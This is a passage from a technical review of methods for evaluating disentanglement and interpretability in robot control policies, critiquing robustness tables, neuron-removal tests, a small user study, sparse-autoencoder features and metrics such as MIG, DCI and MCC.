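| Default: pruning 0.003, leaves of at least 10% | LSTM 0.0216 (NCP 0.0240) | NCP 0.365 (ODE-RNN 0.306) | NCP 0.9551 (GRU 0.9550) |
| Pruning 0.001 | NCP 0.0207 (LSTM 0.0209) | NCP 0.340 (ODE-RNN 0.289) | GRU 0.9558 (FC 0.9519) |
| Pruning 0.01 | LSTM 0.0221 (FC 0.0261) | NCP 0.366 (CfC 0.357) | GRU 0.9598 (NCP 0.9593) |
| Leaves of at least 1% | LSTM 0.0138 (FC 0.0154) | NCP 0.346 (FC 0.282) | GRU 0.9702 (NCP 0.9651) |
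| Leaves of at least 20% | LSTM 0.0284 (NCP 0.0285) | FC 0.380 (NCP 0.343) | FC 0.9475 (ODE-RNN 0.9404) |

One entry in the published MIG table is probably a misprint. It gives the fully connected network 0.0284 at a pruning value of 0.001, compared with 0.3008 at the default. The same change lowers the other five networks' scores by between 0.008 and 0.035, so the intended number was almost certainly 0.284. The correction doesn't affect which network comes first.

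Wang and colleagues report consistent winners for every score except modularity. This is fully correct for decision path accuracy, where the NCP leads in all five settings. The LSTM leads on variance, the NCP on MIG and the CfC on logic conflict, but each in only four of the five. With the misprint corrected, the LSTM is last on MIG in all five settings, so its rank depends far more on the choice of score than on the tree settings.

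The most important exception is the MIG with leaves of at least 20%, where the fully connected network scores 0.380 and the NCP 0.343. If the spread across seeds is similar to that at the default setting, this difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to show that the fully connected network is better but does weaken the claim that the NCP is reliably ahead. The fully connected network's MIG rises by 0.10 between the smallest and largest leaf sizes, which is more than the NCP's lead of 0.06 at the default. The rank correlation between the six networks' scores at the default and largest leaf sizes is 0.94 for variance but only 0.49 for MIG.

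Modularity is the least stable of the three scores. Wang and colleagues describe it as less robust but say its top three networks are still consistent. However, the NCP ranks fourth in two of the five settings. It ranks first only once, by 0.0001, in the default results, which disagree with the main table.

The robustness analysis covers only the pendulum. It doesn't vary the number of bins, the tree depth or the state variables, which could matter as much as the settings it does vary. For example, replacing θ with its cosine and sine could change the paths of every network. The analysis also doesn't change two settings at once, although pruning and leaf size both limit how detailed a tree can be.

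More seeds would help settle the ranking of the architectures. If the published spreads are standard deviations and the NCP's true lead over the ODE-RNN on the pendulum is the observed 0.059, about 10 seeds per architecture would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. On HalfCheetah, where the observed lead is 0.028, the same test would need about 25 seeds per architecture, each with up to 12 million training steps.

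## Checking the factors against behaviour and human understanding

A network can pass all these controls even if the neurons that produced its score have no effect on the robot. Mutual information only measures association, so the evaluator has to test separately whether the policy's actions depend on those neurons' responses.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows that a model can encode a variable without needing it. The paper studies five vision-language-action (VLA) models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In all five, a simple probe on the late layers could identify the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet in one simulated set of tasks, one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction and 100% with the correct one. In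 another set, where the scene doesn't reveal the goal, emptying the instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. The model encoded the instruction in both sets but needed it only in the second, so whether a policy uses a variable can depend on the task.

### Removing neurons from the driving policy

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the driving NCP uses each of its eight command neurons by removing them one at a time. After each removal, they measured the share of the path that the car covered without crashing. This share was 1.00 for the intact network.

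| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of path covered | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Removing neuron 3, 4 or 7 made almost no difference, while removing any of the other five left the car able to cover at most 29% of the path. Wang and colleagues had suspected this from the extracted rules, because neurons 3 and 4 mostly follow the car's speed and the tree for neuron 7 failed to split. If they chose these three before seeing any results, the prediction is impressive, since a random choice of three neurons out of eight would have only a 1 in 56 chance of being right. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the rules are informative about behaviour.

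Neurons 3 and 4 may carry the same information, so that either can replace the other, and the result therefore doesn't show that the policy can do without speed. The published driving profiles include a joint removal of neurons 3 and 7, but removing 3 and 4 together would be a more useful test. The large drops are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues don't specify what replaced a removed response. The usual choice is zero. If a neuron normally stays near 0.6, a constant zero gives the rest of the network an input it has never received, which could cause a crash even if the neuron's variation carried nothing useful. Holding the neuron at its average response would separate the effect of the unfamiliar input from the effect of losing the neuron's information.

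Neurons with little influence still count towards the disentanglement scores. Modularity weights every neuron equally, so up to three-eighths of the NCP's driving average comes from neurons that can be removed one at a time with almost no effect on driving. The evaluator should recompute the average using only the neurons whose removal noticeably affects driving.

### Rewards after a branch

Wang and colleagues used the neuron's response to identify the time steps in each of the two HalfCheetah branches. They then used the rewards that followed, which are given for forward movement, as evidence that both branches are failure modes.

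| Average reward | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "early touchdown" | 5.41 | 5.41 | 6.05 | 6.73 |
| After all other steps | 6.24 | 6.23 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| After "forward flipping" | 7.15 | 6.43 | 5.39 | 5.00 |
| After all other steps | 5.36 | 5.79 | 6.43 | 6.66 |

They attribute the first pattern to the foot braking the robot, and the second to the flip throwing the body forward and then leaving it in a bad pose. But a healthy runner also speeds up and slows down within each stride, so any neuron that marks a phase of the stride would produce a pattern like this. Four steps after an "early touchdown", the reward is above the overall average of about 6.0, which is hard to reconcile with a failure.

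The check is correlational because nobody changed the neuron. The robot's pose determines both the neuron's response and the rewards that follow, so a neuron with no influence on the legs could produce the same table. A better comparison would match each step where the branch is active with steps at the same phase of the stride where it is inactive. Showing that the neuron contributes to the change in reward would still require intervening on the neuron.

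### Intervening on a pseudo-factor

In a network without memory, it is easy to calculate the immediate influence of the last hidden layer. If the pendulum policy's output layer is linear, the torque is

$$a = b + \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

so changing response $z_i$ by $\delta$ changes the torque by exactly $w_i\delta$. Multiplying $|w_i|$ by the standard deviation of $z_i$ gives the neuron's typical influence without any new rollouts. For recurrent networks and earlier layers, the evaluator has to change the response and run the network.

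A pseudo-factor also involves a claim about the state, which needs a separate intervention to test. The tree for the NCP's command neuron 3 splits at an angular velocity of 0.44. The evaluator can vary the velocity in the network's input from 0.34 to 0.54 while holding the angle and the network's memory fixed. If the threshold marks a real boundary, the response should change more over this interval than over others of the same width. A similar change across all of them would mean that the tree has split a smooth response.

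To test whether the policy uses the distinction, the evaluator keeps the state fixed and replaces the neuron's response with one recorded at another time step. Let $D$ be the average change in torque when the replacement comes from a different path, and $S$ the average change when it comes from the same path. If the policy uses the distinction, $D$ should be much larger than $S$. Take a neuron that averages 0.2 on one path and 0.8 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each and an output weight of 0.5. With normally distributed responses, $D$ is about 0.30 and $S$ about 0.06. For a neuron with the same distribution of responses on both paths, $D$ and $S$ are equal. Recorded responses are better replacements than extreme values because the rest of the network has already received them as input, though perhaps not in combination with the current state.

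Side effects take longer to appear, so the evaluator can look for them by comparing two simulator runs from the same saved state, one normal and one with the response replaced for a few steps. In HalfCheetah, replacing a touchdown response should change how the foot lands. The comparison should also cover the other joints, the forward speed and the other neurons' paths. The targeted change index, which Schrum and colleagues used for driving subskills, can summarise how much of the total change is in the intended quantities. Any replacement causes some change, so same-path replacements provide the baseline.

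### Higher scores and shorter rules

Even if the policy uses a factor, people may not understand it. Wang and colleagues relied on *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage and colleagues, 2019), which studied how people work with sets of rules. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people's response time and satisfaction correlate strongly with the size of an explanation and with its number of cognitive chunks, or newly defined concepts. Size includes the number of cases and the complexity of each. Response time and satisfaction don't measure whether people's answers were correct.

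For the decision trees, Wang and colleagues measured the number of paths per neuron, the length of each path and the number of new symbols in the rules. They calculated rank correlations between these measures and the disentanglement scores, setting the signs so that a positive value means better scores go with simpler rules.

| Task | Score | Number of paths | Path length | Cognitive chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
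| Pendulum | Variance | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | MIG | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Pendulum | Modularity | −0.11 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah | Variance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | MIG | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| HalfCheetah | Modularity | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Driving | Variance | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Driving | MIG | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Driving | Modularity | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

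Wang and colleagues conclude that MIG consistently agrees best with explanation quality, and that agreement is better on harder tasks. The first claim needs a small qualification, because in their published figures variance does slightly better than MIG on the number of paths in HalfCheetah.

A more basic difficulty is that the scores and the rules come from the same trees, so they can agree because of how the trees are built. In the robustness tests, raising the pruning value from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the average MIG of all six pendulum networks. Heavier pruning can only remove paths from a tree, so the rules also became simpler, although the networks and their behaviour stayed the same. Networks whose responses happen to produce smaller trees could likewise have higher scores and simpler rules without being easier to understand.

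The driving figures also come from only six networks, one per architecture. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.886 to be significant at the usual two-sided 5% level. MIG's highest value is 0.771, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The claim that harder tasks give better agreement depends heavily on that 0.771.

There also seems to be an error in the driving results. The published scores and path counts reproduce the correlations for variance and MIG exactly, but not those for modularity. The same figures give modularity correlations of 0.77, 0.83 and 0.83 instead of the published 0.26, 0.31 and 0.31, which would put it ahead of MIG. The published correlations would be exactly right if the NCP had the lowest modularity of the six networks, but the table of scores ranks it third. Either the NCP's modularity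 is wrong in that table or the correlations were calculated with a wrong value. Until someone finds out which, the driving results can't establish whether modularity or MIG agrees better with simple rules.

In the other two tasks, the published correlations probably cover all 30 trained policies, since six untied ranks couldn't produce some of the values. Even with more data, much of the pattern comes from the NCP, which has the highest average MIG and by far the fewest paths in both tasks. Across the averages of the other five architectures on HalfCheetah, a higher MIG goes with more complex rules on all three measures, with a correlation of −0.70 for the number of paths. On the pendulum, the correlation for the number of paths also turns negative without the NCP, but those for the other two measures stay positive. Five averages are too few to establish a negative relation, but they suggest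 that the main finding is about one architecture and may not hold for disentanglement in general.

### What ten people could predict

Wang and colleagues also ran a small study with ten people. For each question, participants saw the driving policy's camera image and the rules inferred from its neurons, then picked which of two steering angles they thought the policy would output. One was the real command and the other was a random angle in the opposite direction. Participants could also answer that they didn't know, and tick a box if the rules didn't help.

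| Rules from | Accuracy | Share of answers without a ticked box |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.648 (0.065) | 0.971 (0.078) |
| Other architectures | 0.603 (0.053) | 0.814 (0.021) |

The brackets contain standard deviations. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 if nobody abstains. Participants saw the road as well as the rules, so the higher results don't establish Wang and colleagues' inference that the rules help people understand the robot's decisions. Anyone who can see a left-hand bend can guess that a competent policy will steer left. Wang and colleagues don't report a condition with the image alone, so the rules may have helped a lot, made no difference or reduced accuracy.

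The NCP's lead of 0.045 amounts to about three more correct answers per person out of 62. If the two groups of answers are independent, the lead is about 1.7 standard errors. Even a reliable lead could come from smoother steering, which is easier to predict from the image whatever the policy's rules are. The comparison group may include the ODE-RNN, which never learned to drive well.

The questionnaire had 144 questions, of which 62 concerned the NCP and 62 the other architectures, leaving 20 unexplained. Wang and colleagues recorded participants' response times but didn't include them in the results. They also report a positive correlation between satisfaction and accuracy, but the only published support is two pairs of averages. Satisfaction is a weak measure here because it counts every unticked box as approval, even if the participant ignored it. Wang and colleagues call the study minimal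 and recommend a more rigorous one.

A better study would separate the contribution of the rules from that of the image:

- Each participant answers some questions with the image alone, some with the image and the correct rules, and some with the image and rules from an unrelated moment. Random assignment decides which question appears in which form.
- Every network processes the same recorded clips, so that differences in driving don't change what participants see.
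- Many of the questions come from moments when people with only the image tend to guess wrong, including moments just before a failure.
- Some questions ask what the policy would do if the car were 30 centimetres further left. The simulator supplies the answer.
- The analysis reports abstentions and response times separately, and allows for differences between people and between questions.

Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% with 80% power takes about 1,470 independent answers per condition, or 24 people answering 62 questions each. Since one person's answers are not fully independent, the number needed is higher. Testing whether disentanglement scores predict understanding also requires many policies, because each policy contributes only one score. If the true correlation were 0.5, about 30 policies would be enough, preferably including several from each architecture so that the result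 doesn't depend on the NCP.

### Time and memory in place of readers

Human studies are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how long a policy takes to compute an action and how many bytes it occupies. Both are proxies for simulatability, or how easily a person could work through the policy by hand. Computation time approximates the effort of working out one action, and size approximates the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can be quick to use but long to read, because each decision follows only one path. The two measures therefore resemble a tree's path length and number of paths.

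Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert networks. The policies included linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several variables) and small neural networks. Before comparing the policies, they rewrote each one as plain Python with every operation written out in sequence, a step they call unfolding. Without it, policies of the same type got almost the same result whatever their size, because software libraries hide most of the computation.

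The measures were validated against earlier findings, without new participants. User studies had found trees easier to understand than models based on equations, and computation time gives the same order. Measured in bytes, a neural network can be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which fits Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. This is weak support, since the two measures disagree and each matches a different prior view. Networks that scored better on the measures also took less time to verify formally. That is useful for engineers, but a network with more operations would be expected to take longer to run and to verify, whether or not people understand it.

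These proxies also don't measure whether a policy's variables are meaningful to people, since a test on one of the unlabelled image features in *ReShap* takes about as much time and memory as a test on a joint angle. The proxies depend on the task too. When Kohler and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the results from properties of the task, the number of state variables accounted for 81% of the importance for computation time and 36% for size. Evaluators should therefore compare policies within one task. If a neural policy is explained by trees, they should measure the unfolded trees separately from the network, since people read the trees.

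### Finding features in large robot policies

Large VLA models have too many neurons for people to read a tree for each one. Several teams in 2026 instead trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and interpreted the autoencoders' latents, usually called features. Training doesn't require labels, so the features start without names. Swann and colleagues (2026) selected features using statistics of their activity and named them by comparing that activity with videos of the robot. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, object that this procedure never tests a name on episodes beyond those a person inspected.

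Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, score features without naming them. They first pick the fewest points along the path of the robot's hand that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce the path within a chosen error. These points tend to mark moments such as a grasp or a release. They then group similar moments within each task, using the camera images, the robot's state and the time, and keep the groups that cover at least half of the episodes. A feature scores highly if its activity consistently spikes, rises or falls at these moments. A vision-language model can describe each group, but the descriptions don't affect the scores.

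These events could also serve as factors for MIG or modularity. Because they don't depend on the features, they would avoid much of the circularity of decision paths. Their main limitation is that they capture only changes in the hand's motion, so they would miss an object slipping from the gripper if the hand kept moving normally.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the policy uses the high-scoring features by setting them to zero one at a time and measuring how often the robot still succeeded. They compared these features with ones that are highly active throughout the task and with randomly chosen ones.

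| Part of the model | No change | Event-aligned features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, four layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action part, four layers | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The OpenVLA result is good evidence for the event score because removing the most active features had much less effect, so the drop in success doesn't just reflect how strongly a feature was active. In π0.5's action part, almost any high-ranking feature was essential, so the test can't show that the event-aligned ones are special. Jin and colleagues also found that removing features chosen for one task reduced success on other tasks by nearly the same amount. A drop in success therefore shows that a feature matters, but not that it represents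 a particular event.

Changing a feature's strength can reveal more about its role. In two bowl-placing tasks, strengthening a single feature by half made π0.5 lift the bowl 6.1 or 7.2 centimetres higher, with no failures in 50 trials. However, one of these two features came from the randomly chosen group, so the event score wasn't needed to find it. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

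The autoencoder can also lose information that the policy needs. In OpenVLA's layer 16, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 99.9% of the variance but reduced the success rate from 68% to zero. When Jin and colleagues edited a feature, they avoided this problem by keeping the original activations and adding only the change caused by the edit.

Ahmed and colleagues name features with a fixed rule. They list concepts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next" and label when each is true. Naming requires these labels even though the autoencoder is trained without any. For every feature and concept, they calculate precision, the share of the feature's activations during which the concept is true, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature is active. They name the feature after the concept with the highest recall among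 those that exceed minimum values for both measures. They keep the name only if it also passes on episodes not used to choose it.

Testing names on new episodes is an important improvement over inspection. But a feature that is almost always active can match any very common concept, as with Jiang and colleagues' rules. Comparing precision with the concept's overall frequency would reveal this.

For decisions about movement, Ahmed and colleagues then clamped the named feature, holding it at a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps with the named movement from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00 for 12 of 14 concepts. Random features of equal magnitude didn't steer the arm. This is stronger evidence for the names than a drop in success, because the movement changed in the predicted direction. However, the clamp is a fixed multiple of the feature's highest recorded value,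 so the result shows only what the feature can do at that strength. Replacing its activity with recorded values would test its effect in normal operation.

Removing a single feature may also have no effect because other features carry the same information. Grant and colleagues found no effect for 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested. They had chosen features using a score that multiplies how much more active a feature was in tasks involving a concept, measured in standard deviations, by how often it was among the most active features. This score can't distinguish an object from its usual position if the two always occur together in the data.

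Grant and colleagues recorded activations from two late layers of π0.5's action part during one task and inserted them during another. On a physical robot arm, the inserted activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials. The team then moved the object 10–15 centimetres from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

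Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy represents a movement tied to fixed coordinates. The evidence is strong for the layers they replaced, but those layers are close to the final action, so inserting their activations partly replays the movement. Without the insertion, the policy went to the object's new position, so some earlier part of the network must be tracking the object. Someone who watched only the original recordings could have labelled the late activations "reaching for the block". The researchers had to move the block to show that these activations encode a place.

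## Comparing surrogate measures with ground-truth benchmarks

Moving the block was a conclusive test for Grant and colleagues because they knew its old and new positions. Benchmarks with known factors give the true factor values for every sample, so an evaluator can compute a surrogate measure and a ground-truth score on the same network and see whether they agree.

### Robots with known factors

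Gondal and colleagues introduced the MPI3D dataset in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019). A robotic arm moves an object in front of a camera, and the images cover every combination of seven factors. The dataset also has two simulated copies, one realistic and one simple.

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used TriFinger, a platform with robotic fingers that handle a cube. The factors in their data are correlated, unlike those in MPI3D. They found that disentanglement was a good predictor of performance on data outside the training range. In a later study, they trained 240 image representations and more than 10,000 policies based on them. A representation's generalisation on a simple prediction task reliably predicted how well its policies generalised.

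*CausalWorld* (2020) simulates a similar platform, with tasks such as pushing and stacking blocks. Users can set variables such as the blocks' masses, sizes, colours and positions.

| Benchmark | Known factors | Size | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Object colour (6 values), shape (6) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm positions (40 each) | 1,036,800 images per version | None |
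| TriFinger images | Three joint angles, and the cube's position, rotation and colour | About 1 million simulated images and over 1,800 real ones | None in the image set; over 10,000 in the later study |
| CausalWorld | Any variable the simulator lets the user set | As many rollouts as the evaluator records | Baselines for some tasks |

Evaluators can use MPI3D to test a score on images of a real robot, but it contains no behaviour to explain. The later TriFinger study includes plenty of behaviour, but its disentanglement scores measure the image representation the policies receive, not the policies' neurons. CausalWorld is the best fit for policy neurons, although the evaluator has to train the policies and record their responses.

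### Known factors and conflicting scores

Even with perfect labels, two scores can rank the same networks in opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues varied one unit at a time in two VAEs trained on 3D Shapes, and the two looked similarly disentangled. One had a mutual information gap (MIG) of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other scored 0.33 and 0.94. The rankings differ partly because MIG measures compactness, whereas DCI disentanglement measures modularity.

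The scores also estimate the link between units and factors differently. For one VAE, the importance values from boosted decision trees suggested that object colour and size were the most entangled factors, while mutual information suggested viewing angle and wall colour. Locatello and colleagues recommend summarising the links as DCI does, ideally with both estimates. The boosted trees predict known factors from the units, whereas Wang and colleagues' trees predict a neuron from the state, so a good DCI score doesn't validate factors built from decision paths.

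Agreement between scores on an easy dataset is weak evidence that they will agree on a harder one. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that most scores agree on dSprites but only mildly on more realistic images. Locatello and colleagues got fairly stable rankings from 10,000 examples but much less stable ones from 100. A set of repetitive rollouts may contain no more information than those 100 examples.

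### Correlated factors and false positives

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied when a score gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data. They built artificial representations from known factors, so training problems could not affect the results. Their taxonomy has two axes. One describes how the factors depend on each other, illustrated with an electrical circuit:

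| Relation between factors | In the circuit | In a robot evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Temperature and current are set separately | Object colour and camera height in MPI3D |
| Correlated | A thermostat links temperature and current | Two behaviours that agree on 90% of time steps |
| One factor determines another | Resistance follows from temperature | The two paths of a tree with a single split |
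| Several factors jointly determine another | Voltage is current times resistance | The pendulum's energy, given its angle and velocity |

The circuit's four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, and the data don't determine which two to call the factors. The other axis describes whether each unit in the representation follows one factor or a mixture, whether there are more or fewer units than factors, and whether several units share a factor.

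Their clearest failure concerns the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which 25 of the 62 papers in their review used. It pairs each factor with a different unit so that the average absolute correlation is as high as possible. Take two factors $v_1$ and $v_2$ with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and two units that mix them:

$$z_1 = v_1 + \varepsilon v_2, \qquad z_2 = \varepsilon v_1 + v_2, \qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

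The covariance of $z_1$ and $v_1$ is $1+\varepsilon\rho$, and the variance of $z_1$ is $1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho$. The same holds for $z_2$ and $v_2$, so

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the MCC rises from 0.89 for independent factors to 0.99 when their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, although the units are equally mixed in both cases. An even worse representation has two identical units, each equal to $v_1+v_2$. It loses all information about the difference between the factors, yet its MCC is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, or 0.97 when $\rho = 0.9$. A policy that kept angle and velocity closely correlated could therefore make almost any unit that tracks either of them look disentangled.

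### Dependent factors and false negatives

DCI can make the opposite mistake. Suppose that $v_2 = v_1^3$ and that each unit copies one factor perfectly. Decision trees can predict $v_2$ equally well from either unit, because cubing a number doesn't change the order of its values. If the trees divide importance evenly between the two units, each unit appears to encode two factors. The disentanglement score then falls to 0.83 with five factors in total, but only to 0.98 with twenty. Joshi and colleagues also saw a dip that shrank as they added factors.

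A linear predictor avoids this dip because each factor's own unit already predicts it perfectly, so the predictor gives the other unit no weight. Joshi and colleagues instead say the reason is that $v_1$ and $v_1^3$ are uncorrelated for a normal distribution, but the correlation is 0.77.

They also count DCI's near-zero scores for mixed representations as false negatives, since the units together still contain all the information. Those scores are wrong only if the evaluator wants to know whether the factors can be recovered. Their mixing method applies random rotations, so every unit normally depends on every factor, even in the mildest case, which they treat as unmixed. A score that measures whether each unit follows one factor should therefore be low.

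### Four properties for future scores

Joshi and colleagues propose four properties that a score should have and rate the existing scores on each.

| Property | MCC | $R^2$ | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between factors doesn't change the score | no | yes | partly | no |
| Leaving out a redundant factor costs nothing, and leaving out an independent one lowers the score | no | partly | partly | no |
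| Extra units that add no information don't change the score | no | no | no | no |
| Units unrelated to the factors score about zero | no | yes | partly | partly |

Their checklist recommends $R^2$ when factors are correlated. But $R^2$ here measures how well all the units together predict the factors, so a thoroughly rotated representation can still score 1. It passes the correlation test partly because it doesn't measure units individually, so it can't replace a disentanglement score.

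DCI can overlook missing factors because a factor that no unit predicts gets no importance and drops out of the weighted average. In theory, a representation that loses nine of ten factors can still score 1. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, however, the score fell steadily as factors were lost, perhaps because many tree implementations scale each factor's importance values to sum to 1 even when the predictions are worthless.

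For a linear mixture of five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as factors to 0.80 with ten times as many. This is probably because a few of the many random mixtures are close to a single factor, and the trees rely on those. A large policy network could therefore score higher than a small one without having learned a better representation.

For units unrelated to the factors, Joshi and colleagues warn that MCC is unreliable once the number of units $m$ exceeds a tenth of the number of samples $n$. Their own approximation for the score from pure noise,

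$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}},$$

doesn't support a fixed ratio. When $m/n$ is 0.1, the formula gives 0.21 for 10 units and 0.02 for 4,096. What matters most is the number of independent samples. A 128-unit layer scored on rollouts worth 100 independent steps would get about 0.31 from noise. The best safeguard is the one they also recommend, which is to score random units with the same number of samples and report the result.

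### What pseudo-factors inherit

Decision paths are dependent by construction, so the problems with dependent factors apply to every tree-based evaluation. The earlier network A, for example, would have an ordinary DCI disentanglement of 0.5 even though neither neuron mixes angle and velocity, because each neuron's importance is divided between the two paths of its own tree.

The published rules for the pendulum's neural circuit policy (NCP) contain 15 paths, all functions of two state variables. Counting degrees of freedom doesn't carry over exactly, because Joshi and colleagues' taxonomy excludes discrete factors, but their properties still help to sort the weaknesses of the tree-based scores. Wang and colleagues' calibration term partly addresses correlation. The scores can't detect a factor that no tree found, which is how network B got a perfect score without tracking velocity. Extra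 units add paths to the list as well as neurons to the comparison. A neuron can't be unrelated to factors that come from its own responses, so for the test with unrelated units, the evaluator has to use neurons that are unrelated to the state and fit new trees to them.

The definition from Almudévar and Ortega allows for dependence. Besides the earlier conditions about other factors and other units, it has two more:

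- Once the factor is known, the unit gives no information about nuisances, meaning irrelevant features of the input such as shadows on the road.
- All the units together contain everything that the input reveals about the factor.

A minimal unit always meets the conditions about other factors and nuisances. The remaining two conditions are equivalent to sufficiency, meaning that the unit contains all the information the input has about its factor. The earlier unit that copied one of two correlated behaviours is both minimal and sufficient, although its ordinary modularity was only 0.72.

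Minimality is stricter than the two conditions it replaces, so the equivalence Almudévar and Ortega claim between disentanglement and their two requirements holds in only one direction. For example, a neuron in a driving policy might follow road curvature but respond slightly more when either the speed is high or there is a shadow, but not both. If high speed and shadow are independent and each occurs half the time, then once the curvature is known, the neuron reveals nothing about either one separately. It still reveals something about their combination, so it isn't minimal. Minimality is the better test for camera-based policies because it can detect such a response without labels for the shadows.

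The definition also suggests how to group decision paths. Suppose the NCP's command neuron 3 had a different constant response on each of its five paths. The neuron would be sufficient but not minimal for the single factor "path 3 is on", because its response also distinguishes the other four paths from one another. It would be both sufficient and minimal if the whole tree were treated as one factor with five values. That factor is informative only for scoring other networks, because fitting the tree to this neuron nearly guarantees the result.

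### Choosing a model on one benchmark for use on another

Choosing the best training method on a labelled benchmark and reusing it on the robot could avoid the need for labels there. Locatello and colleagues tested this approach for image models in 2019. They picked the method and regularisation strength that scored highest on one dataset, retrained with another random seed, and compared the retrained model with a randomly chosen one. The table gives the share of trials in which the selected setting did at least as well as the random choice. The 2020 version of the study added the MPI3D dataset and another score.

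| Where they compared the models | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same dataset | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same dataset | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different dataset | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different dataset | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Ties count as wins, and there were 36 settings. If both models in a comparison had the same seed, they would be identical 1 time in 36, so chance would be about 51.4%. An improvement from 51.4% to 52.7% is of almost no practical use.

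These results are for image models from several years ago, and later evidence is more encouraging when the two datasets are closely related. With MPI3D, Gondal and colleagues found that trained models transferred poorly from simulation to the real robot, but simulation worked well for selecting a model and its settings. Agreement between seeds, as measured by Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, can also help select individual image models without labels. For a robot policy, a simulated copy of the same robot and task is therefore a more promising place to choose a method than a general image benchmark. How well that choice carries over to scores for a policy's neurons is still unknown.

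### Recovering a block of variables

All the scores above test for individual variables, but robot data may not contain enough information to separate them. If a robot always changes two joints together, the data can show which information is about the pair but not how to divide it between the joints. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, aim to recover such a group as a block. CRL, or causal representation learning, tries to recover hidden variables and the influences between them. A set of units recovers a block if the units and the block's variables determine each other exactly.

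Their method compares data from two conditions, such as before and after a change in how some joints move. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the probability densities of the hidden variables $z$ in the two conditions. If the change affects only variables in the block, and nothing outside the block influences them, then the gradient

$$\nabla_z \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

is zero in every direction outside the block. A classifier that learns to distinguish the two conditions provides an estimate of this ratio without joint labels. Training then penalises the representation if the ratio depends on units outside a designated set.

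The theorem guarantees recovery if the representation reconstructs the images perfectly and confines the ratio's gradients to a set of units the size of the block. The conditions must also differ in enough ways to span the whole block, the samples must be independent, and the number of hidden variables must be known.

Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on images of a simulated Panda arm with six varying joint angles, seen from two cameras. In data that met the standard assumptions for recovering single variables, they estimated each joint separately. The typical error, calculated from the published squared errors, ranged from about 7° to 27° across joints. They call this accuracy comparable to that of a supervised method trained on about 6,500 labelled poses, although their average squared error was about 30% higher than that method's. They trained without joint angles, but they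 built each pair of conditions to change one particular joint and used 1,000 labelled samples to calibrate the estimates.

The next experiment used videos in which a simple controller moved the arm between positions. Successive frames were no longer independent, other joints moved along with the target joint, and the network had more units than there were joint angles. The table shows the $R^2$ for predicting the six angles from the units.

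| Units | Penalty strength | Six designated units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

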